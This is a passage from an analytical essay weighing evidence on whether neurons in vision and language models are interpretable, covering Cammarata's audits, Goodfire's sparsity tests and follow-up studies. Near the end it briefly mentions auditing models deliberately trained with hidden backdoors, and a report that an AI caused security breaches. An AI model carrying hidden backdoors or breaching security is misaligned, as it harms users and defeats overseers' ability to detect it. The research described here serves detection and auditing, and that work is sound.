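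| With fewer neurons | More unrelated mixtures | Broader concepts | More accidental pairs |
| With plenty of neurons | Mixtures disappear | Narrower concepts, with some offshoots | A few mixtures remain |
| Retrained from another start | Pairs often change, unless the features are related | Similar links reappear | Pairs change |

The prediction about what shares a neuron may be the easiest to test. Unlike superposition, recursive generalization can easily spread a neuron to things that occur together, as with the dogs in the canola field. Researchers could list pairs of concepts that often appear in the same photograph and pairs that almost never do, then count how often each kind shares a neuron. If the pairs that almost never appear together, and have nothing else in common, share neurons more often, that would favour superposition. Researchers would need to choose the pairs before looking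 at the neurons.

### Features that no single neuron shows

Gorton's (2024) study of the first five layers of the original InceptionV1, including 3b, is harder to fit into Cammarata's account. Her sparse autoencoders had twice as many directions as neurons in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in 3a and 3b. In 3b, that meant 3,840 directions for 480 neurons.

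Besides the missing curve detectors, Gorton found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. Of her results, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that individual neurons are the interpretable parts of a network, because those neurons made sense only in combination with others.

The missing curve detectors are less of a problem. An angle can take any value, and ten neurons can represent angles between their own by firing together. A sparse autoencoder with enough directions can give an in-between angle its own direction. This shows that combinations of neurons carry information that no single neuron does, which Cammarata doesn't deny. It isn't evidence that the network packs unrelated things together, since these are all curves. She could also split some polysemantic neurons into narrower parts, but that isn't evidence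 of it either, because one could do the same to a V detector.

高 also reports a result that seems to contradict Gorton's. When Cammarata examined features from sparse autoencoders, they responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. 高 concludes that the features researchers had celebrated for years may be artifacts of the method. But both results could be true. If two neighbouring curve detectors are 36 degrees apart and each responds to curves within 45 degrees of its own angle, a direction that adds them together can respond over a range of 126 degrees, compared with 90 for either neuron. That direction is broader if every weak response counts, but it can still respond most strongly at the angle midway between the two neurons, which no neuron specializes in. Its breadth will also depend on the sparsity penalty and the number of directions. A fair comparison would have to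 use Gorton's autoencoders and count activations the same way for neurons and directions.

### Newer models tested on people

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked a question close to Cammarata's in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* and got nearly the opposite answer. They ran the same test as Borowski and colleagues, in which people guess which of two images activates a unit more, on 767 units from nine vision models.

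Neither bigger models nor bigger training sets made the units easier to predict. None of the newer models did better than InceptionV1, and the latest ones seemed to do worse. One of the nine models was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. 高 cites ConvNeXt as one architecture in which more than 99% of last-layer neurons are clear.

A 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the human participants with software that judges how similar two images are. Its scores correlated well with the human results, so they could apply it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appeared within a model as it trained. These results sharpen the disagreement with Cammarata, who, according to 高, says that the better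 a model performs, the easier it is to interpret.

Differences in measurement probably explain some of this. The guessing test hardly penalizes a neuron for mixing concepts. Suppose a neuron responds equally to cats and cars, and a participant sees nine photographs that activate it strongly. The chance that all nine show the same subject is only 1 in 256, so the participant will nearly always see both and recognize either one in a new photograph. The neuron gets a high score even though it is clearly polysemantic. Conversely, a participant who doesn't notice that a fox and a fireboat share a V shape may do badly on a neuron with a single meaning. So InceptionV1 could have many mixed neurons and still score higher on this test than a newer model whose neurons each have one subtle meaning.

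Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from throughout each network, while Cammarata's figure is for the last layer, which changed the most. The models in Zimmermann's comparison also differ in many ways at once, whereas Cammarata changed the architecture and kept size and data the same. His changes might make InceptionV1 more readable even if newer models are generally no more readable than older ones.

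But these differences don't remove the conflict. If nearly every neuron in a layer is easy to interpret, people should be able to use the interpretations to predict what the neurons do. The participants weren't experts, and their pictures came from older methods, so Cammarata's pictures might have helped them more. This is easy to check by repeating the test on his retrained network, which is available. The guessing test is the cruder of the two kinds of evidence, but it measures prediction and doesn't depend on the person who proposed the theory. Its results are a serious reason to doubt that the 99% figure holds for modern vision models in general.

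### What a blind rating study would need

高 reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, asked whether a network's "cleanliness" could become a standard industry measure. Cammarata replied that this wouldn't be difficult and suggested controlling activations and running ablations. In the essay he is more cautious about reducing a network to one score, which he considers a rough guide, not something to optimize directly. A study comparing the old and new InceptionV1 could use several scores, as long as the raters didn't know which network they were looking at.

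The raters would see pictures, all made with the same tools, of randomly chosen neurons from every layer of both networks. The pictures should cover the whole range of activations, because mixing may show only in the weaker ones. Each rater would write a description of the neuron, and a second person would use it to predict the neuron's activations on new photographs. This would distinguish accurate descriptions from those that only sound plausible. Two people should describe each neuron independently, since nobody yet knows how often they would agree.

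The study also needs controls that should fail the test. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses random directions as a baseline for language models, and they would be useful here too. A more specific control would be a fake neuron, made by mixing the photographs that activate two unrelated neurons. If raters describe the fakes as one concept with a few offshoots, they will also find recursive generalization in neurons that mix things arbitrarily. Cammarata's claim would be much stronger if raters reliably spotted the fakes and still found few such mixtures among the real neurons.

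Besides predicting activations, one can examine what a neuron contributes to the model's output. In language models, Shone and Dunlap studied both this and what makes a neuron fire. For InceptionV1, one could show raters only the labels that each last-layer neuron supports and see whether their descriptions match those of people who saw only the photographs.

A sample of a few hundred neurons would be large enough. If raters found no unreadable neurons among 300 chosen at random from the modernized last layer, the true share would very likely be below 1%, which is about what Cammarata reports. Just 50 from each network would show whether the difference between the old and new last layers is anywhere near as large as he describes.

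## Language-model neurons measured again in 2026

In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues could count at most 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable. In October 2026, he put the share for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, at roughly 90%. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become. But other researchers have since measured language-model neurons, and it is now hard to argue that almost all of them are unreadable.

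### How a neuron writes to the residual stream

For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every block reads and adds to. The list has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL and 5,120 in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

In most current models, a neuron in an MLP block has two sets of input weights, a "gate" g and an "up" vector u. If x is the residual stream, the neuron's activation is

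a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. If the gate's total is 4, an up total of 3 gives an activation of about 11.8, and an up total of −3 gives about −11.8. If the gate's total is −4, the gate is closed, and the activation is only about 0.2 in size for either up total.

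An open gate can therefore produce a strong activation of either sign, so it makes sense to study a neuron's positive and negative poles separately. GPT-2's neurons have only one set of input weights, and their activations never fall below about −0.17, so only the positive pole can have much effect.

Each neuron also has a fixed output vector w. The MLP block multiplies each neuron's vector by its activation and adds the results to the residual stream:

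x_new = x + Σ aᵢ wᵢ

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The context determines how strongly the neuron pushes the model and in which of two opposite directions, but the vector stays the same even if the neuron fires on ten different kinds of text. The 2023 project described only the text that made a neuron fire, not what the neuron then added.

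### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata calls his audits of Qwen3-32B preliminary. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so that remainder would be roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

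Counting poles makes the result look a little better than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent and 90% of poles had one main function, 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole. A neuron whose positive pole detects the *Titanic* and whose negative pole detects contract law would count as two poles with one function each, though a researcher in 2020 might have called the neuron polysemantic. But counting poles is defensible, because a neuron can't be strongly positive and strongly negative on the same token.

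The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation one includes. The *Titanic* neuron's strong activations are on text about the ship, but its weak ones may be on text about other voyages, or about steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related subjects like these. In the sets he has examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer 97% when he considers only strong activations, but these samples are small.

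No standard cut-off separates weak activations from strong ones. One rule counts the top few percent of a neuron's activations as strong, and another counts everything above some fraction of its maximum. If a neuron's maximum is 20 and its top 3% of activations start at 2, an activation of 3 is strong under the first rule but not under a cut-off at half the maximum. Cammarata leans towards trusting each neuron's own range and is somewhat against standardizing the rule across neurons. That may well fit the neurons better, but it makes the percentage harder for others to reproduce.

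His tools also made mistakes. They attributed some "unrelated jobs" to the *Titanic* neuron, but on inspection it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool had missed this because it analyzed each activation using only the text before it. Cammarata writes that a closer look at such "unrelated jobs" almost always turns up something similar.

This is good reason to doubt the failures, but rechecking only the failures can only raise the share that pass. Some of the poles that passed must also be mistakes, for example where the tool accepted a vague description that covers two separate things. A fair audit would recheck a random sample of the passes just as carefully.

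Cammarata doesn't consider the number very important. He included it because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he thinks it matters much more why things share a neuron. That is reasonable if the aim is to choose between superposition and recursive generalization, his account of neurons growing from one pattern to related ones. But the 2023 percentages did a lot to discourage people from studying neurons, so the new one will probably be influential too.

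### The same neurons as in 2023

Cammarata's re-audit of GPT-2 XL covers the same neurons that researchers tried to explain with GPT-4 in 2023. If more of them now count as readable, the reason must be better tools or a more lenient standard, not newer architectures.

Someone could tell those two apart by writing new descriptions with today's tools and scoring them with the 2023 correlation test. If many more neurons passed the old cut-off of about 0.7, better explanations would account for the change. If the scores barely moved while the audit called most neurons readable, most of the change would come from a different definition of "readable".

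A high share for GPT-2 XL wouldn't be directly comparable with the 90% for Qwen3-32B, since each GPT-2 neuron has only one pole that matters much. But it would mean the 2023 count was wrong about the model it measured, which would undermine that count as evidence about what neurons are like.

### Switching off the weak activations

In the essay's companion paper, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The paper lists three ways neurons could have turned out to be intractable: they might rarely have an identifiable role, they might fire strongly on inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

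They first tested how much the weak activations matter. On each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss were 2, a typical p would be e⁻², or 13.5%. A 2.9% rise in the loss would lower that to about 12.8%. The predictions do get worse, but only slightly, considering that more than nine tenths of the activations are switched off.

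Removing the smallest activations always does the least damage, so the result needs a comparison. A rough baseline is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, which is close to what a random rotation of the neurons would produce. The largest 7.8% of those numbers would hold only about 38% of the total squared activation, so cutting the rest would remove most of the signal. Real neuron activations must be much more concentrated than that for the cut to do so little damage, which suggests that neurons are a natural set of units for the model.

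Average loss can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which the gate and up totals are both negative. Their product is positive but small because the gate is nearly closed, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will tend to discard double-negative ones. Some weak activations apparently matter more to reasoning than the 2.9% figure suggests.

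This test bears directly on superposition because the toy networks of 2022 suggested that mixing shows up mainly in weak activations. Tigges and colleagues show that the model can predict text nearly as well without most weak activations, and that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their range or below the 3rd. They don't show that weak activations are free of mixing. A skeptic can also reply that the modest rise in loss may come from losing rare but important abilities.

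### Deciding what counts as one job

To find out how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it in each context and how later parts of the model use its output. They then grouped similar patterns of connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far larger effects than the others. The rest had a small number of modes, and some of these neurons are, in the paper's words, "genuinely polysemantic".

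One neuron in the paper responds mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Whether the two are related is debatable, since Colorado does get tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues don't have to decide, because they look mainly at how the model uses each firing and treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. They cite the psychologists Murphy and Medin, who argued in 1985 that resemblance alone doesn't hold a category together and that people's theories about its members play a large part.

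This definition works well for the V-shaped cats and cars, because a later layer could use the shape in the same way whether it belongs to a cat or a car. But it also makes the count depend on the clustering method. *NeuronScope*, which clusters the meanings of a neuron's triggers instead, found an average of about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B before refining its explanations. It explains a neuron's role in expressing causes separately from its role with prepositions. The same neuron could therefore be accurately described as having one mode and five meanings.

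### Predicting and provoking a neuron

AI agents wrote the descriptions and could run experiments on a neuron instead of just reading the five excerpts that activated it most strongly. Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions could predict the neuron's behaviour.

In the easiest test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and a passage, then decided whether the neuron would fire. It distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Random text seldom resembles a neuron's real trigger, so a description that is too broad, such as "the word stop" for the "don't stop" neuron, can still score well.

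The 95% is also little guide to how reliable the judge would be on ordinary text, where most neurons are usually inactive. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 out of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The judge correctly flags 95 of the 100 passages but wrongly flags 495 of the others, so only about one in six of its flags is correct. Anyone who wanted to monitor a model with these descriptions would need to know the rates of missed firings and false alarms separately.

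The simulation test is harder and probably more informative. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, token by token. They measured the damage this repaired as a share of the most that could be repaired:

recovery = (L_off − L_simulated) / (L_off − L_best)

Here L_off is the loss with the neuron off, L_simulated is the loss with the predicted values, and L_best is the loss at the ceiling. The result was 73%. For instance, if switching off the neuron raised the loss from 2.000 to 2.010 and the best possible repair brought it back to 2.002, the predicted values would bring it to about 2.004.

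A description that scores 73% captures most of what the neuron does for the model when it fires strongly. This is a much better test than the 2023 correlation because it gives more weight to the activations that the model depends on. But the figure leaves out weak activations and is relative to a ceiling, so it doesn't mean the simulation undid 73% of all the damage.

The judge model could also use the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Vague descriptions would be unlikely to allow this. But text that produces a neuron's strongest response shows little about what causes its weaker ones.

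### One neuron for two Johns

Shone and Dunlap, who worked through Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied neurons by their effect on a model's output. Their best example is a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about who wrote a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and both times the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Someone who saw only the questions, and not this effect, would call the neuron polysemantic.

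An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only for its negative activations, so the neuron contributes −w, the reverse of its output vector. A method that used only positive activations would miss the useful half of this neuron.

Shone and Dunlap used a technique they call the J-lens to read output vectors on a larger scale. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Under superposition, such double contributions should be common, with other neurons cancelling the unwanted part, so this result counts against widespread superposition in these neurons. The 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons. It may also be too low, because a second concept that the J-lens can't detect wouldn't be counted.

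Shone and Dunlap also answered two other common objections to studying neurons. One was that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, but when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The other was that facts are spread over many neurons. It does usually take changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they could still be interpreted.

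Their second article tested whether this is useful. Neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given further training. These results matter because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of whether a description sounds right. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, picking them by their apparent meaning should have worked badly.

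### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of dense models, which don't use experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

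| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions at one per second would take more than three days, and that would cover a single token. This is consistent with Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, since a model can have many neurons that each have a clear job. But "clean" is a misleading word for the model as a whole, because someone would still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of readable parts produce one prediction.

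Part of the increase may come from how the test sets its limit, which is a 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their limit is smaller in absolute terms. The test would allow a rise of 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for a large model with a loss of 2. The large model therefore has to stay closer to its original predictions, which probably takes more neurons.

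inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure flatters Goodfire's model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. The 4,096 neurons belong to the chosen experts alone. If the shared expert has another 512, as inneratom-ai's numbers imply, the model really kept 832 of 4,608 active neurons, or about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all of them together, the model needed 12% to stay within the limit. Since even the small correction raises the share by half, the headline figure should carry a note, but 12% is still a small part of the layer.

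The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only computer code, a neuron in that expert that reacts to brackets never receives poetry, which it might also react to. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering method, and neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

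Because the router is part of the model, a neuron's behaviour on text it never receives arguably doesn't matter for predicting what the model will do, but it matters more for judging whether neurons are clean by nature. Cammarata reports that dense models look roughly similar to mixture-of-experts models in his audits. If independent tests confirm this, the router can't be the main explanation for clean neurons.

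### Superposition in the stream, if not in the neurons

Superposition could also exist only in the residual stream, as Linsefors expects. Qwen3-32B illustrates why compression is more necessary in the stream than in the neurons. Each of its 64 MLP blocks has 25,600 neurons, and all 1.6 million neurons write to the same 5,120 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles. Each block has five times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, which leaves more room to represent features separately.

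Her main argument concerns noise. Suppose k neurons are active with a strength of 1 and write random vectors of length 1 into a stream with d dimensions. A later neuron looking for one particular vector picks up a little of all the others, and these small errors add up to roughly

noise ≈ √(k / d)

With 25,600 active neurons and 5,120 dimensions, the noise is about 2.2, more than twice the signal. With 1,280 active neurons, it falls to 0.5. A model can probably still work with that much noise in the stream, but if each neuron also mixed several features, every step would add more errors. Linsefors doubts that correcting them would be a good use of a model's capacity. This calculation is only a guide, because real output vectors aren't random, but it shows why superposition everywhere would either let errors build up or take up capacity to correct them.

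She also points out that Goodfire's VPD method splits a model's weights into fewer active MLP components than the model has MLP neurons. If each neuron carried several features, one would expect more components than neurons. This evidence depends on VPD separating the components correctly, and it could be merging some that the model uses separately.

One difficulty is that language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. Combinations of neurons can account for this without any neuron having an arbitrary meaning, since a thousand neurons taken five at a time allow more than eight trillion combinations. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts run through several related neurons fits this explanation. But interpreting a model would then require reading combinations as well as individual neurons, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*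 reports that Cammarata concedes it is still an open question how much combinations matter.

Other researchers at Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson, still assume the older view that neurons are polysemantic. Their August 2026 paper, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examines a problem that remains after someone has separated the features. Because features interact through the crowded residual stream, two unrelated features can still have a large weight between them. The paper calls these connections interference weights and defines them as either irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

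In InceptionV1, Cammarata's team could explain a curve detector by looking at its large weights. This method is harder to apply to a transformer, even if every neuron is readable, because a large weight between two neurons may mean nothing if the two are never active together. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many weights between features went unused across millions of tokens. Researchers therefore have to observe which connections a model uses on real text, as Tigges and colleagues did when they traced circuits, rather than just read the weights like a program.

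### Which texts the neurons were tested on

Any result of this kind depends on the text that researchers run through the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but asked what its test data contained. People want interpretability largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen, where an explanation that works on familiar text may fail. testingthewaters suggests, as a simple standard, that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

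The post lists texts worth trying, including malicious prompts, random gibberish, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. The puzzles seem the hardest to explain with a catalogue of neuron descriptions. If a prompt contains a new game, no neuron already represents its rules, so the model has to represent them using neurons that normally do other things.

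Goodfire's newly written texts are a partial reply, because they activated neurons more strongly than anything in the 10 billion tokens. But Goodfire wrote them to activate each neuron in the way its description predicted, so they were unlikely to reveal a use that nobody had thought of. Shone and Dunlap came closer to what testingthewaters wants by auditing models that researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden backdoors or other bad behaviour. They found that the extra training reused functions that neurons already had, so an auditor could start from the ordinary meanings of the neurons that changed. It is unclear whether this would also work for bad behaviour that arises by accident.

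### How other researchers reacted

The essay drew both extreme praise and extreme criticism in October. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts thought it was little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

Potts's first criticism was fair in October, when Cammarata had published only preliminary estimates for language models. The companion paper then came out on 10 November, and Shone and Dunlap published on 23 November. Other people can now try to repeat the measurements, and Goodfire has put an atlas of neurons online for anyone to inspect. "Hunch" still seems about right for the claim that recursive generalization explains most of the remaining mixtures.

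Jacob Hilton worried that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models is hard to check because nobody has defined a unit for measuring that understanding, but the 23-model study supports his general point. Cammarata has partly agreed, saying that some people took his claims too far and that he isn't offering a full solution.

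Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. His view is consistent with all the 2026 measurements. If the field's main task is to catch a model behaving badly, the relevant comparison is between neurons and the alternatives. So far neurons have roughly matched trained methods at steering and done worse than trained classifiers at detection. Their advantage is that they come with the model, so using them doesn't require training a second model or labeling examples first.

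### The commercial interest

The essay and the companion paper come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result. The Information reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with the startup several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The two companies discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. Choices such as leaving out the shared expert deserve more scrutiny when they favour the company that made them, though Goodfire's commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong.

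Shone and Dunlap are more independent, though not completely, because Anthropic backs Goodfire. But Anthropic did more than any other company to develop the case against neurons, so it would not obviously want a result that favours them. inneratom-ai has invited Goodfire's researchers to point out mistakes in the 23-model study, and is preparing a labelling study to test the 90% claim itself.
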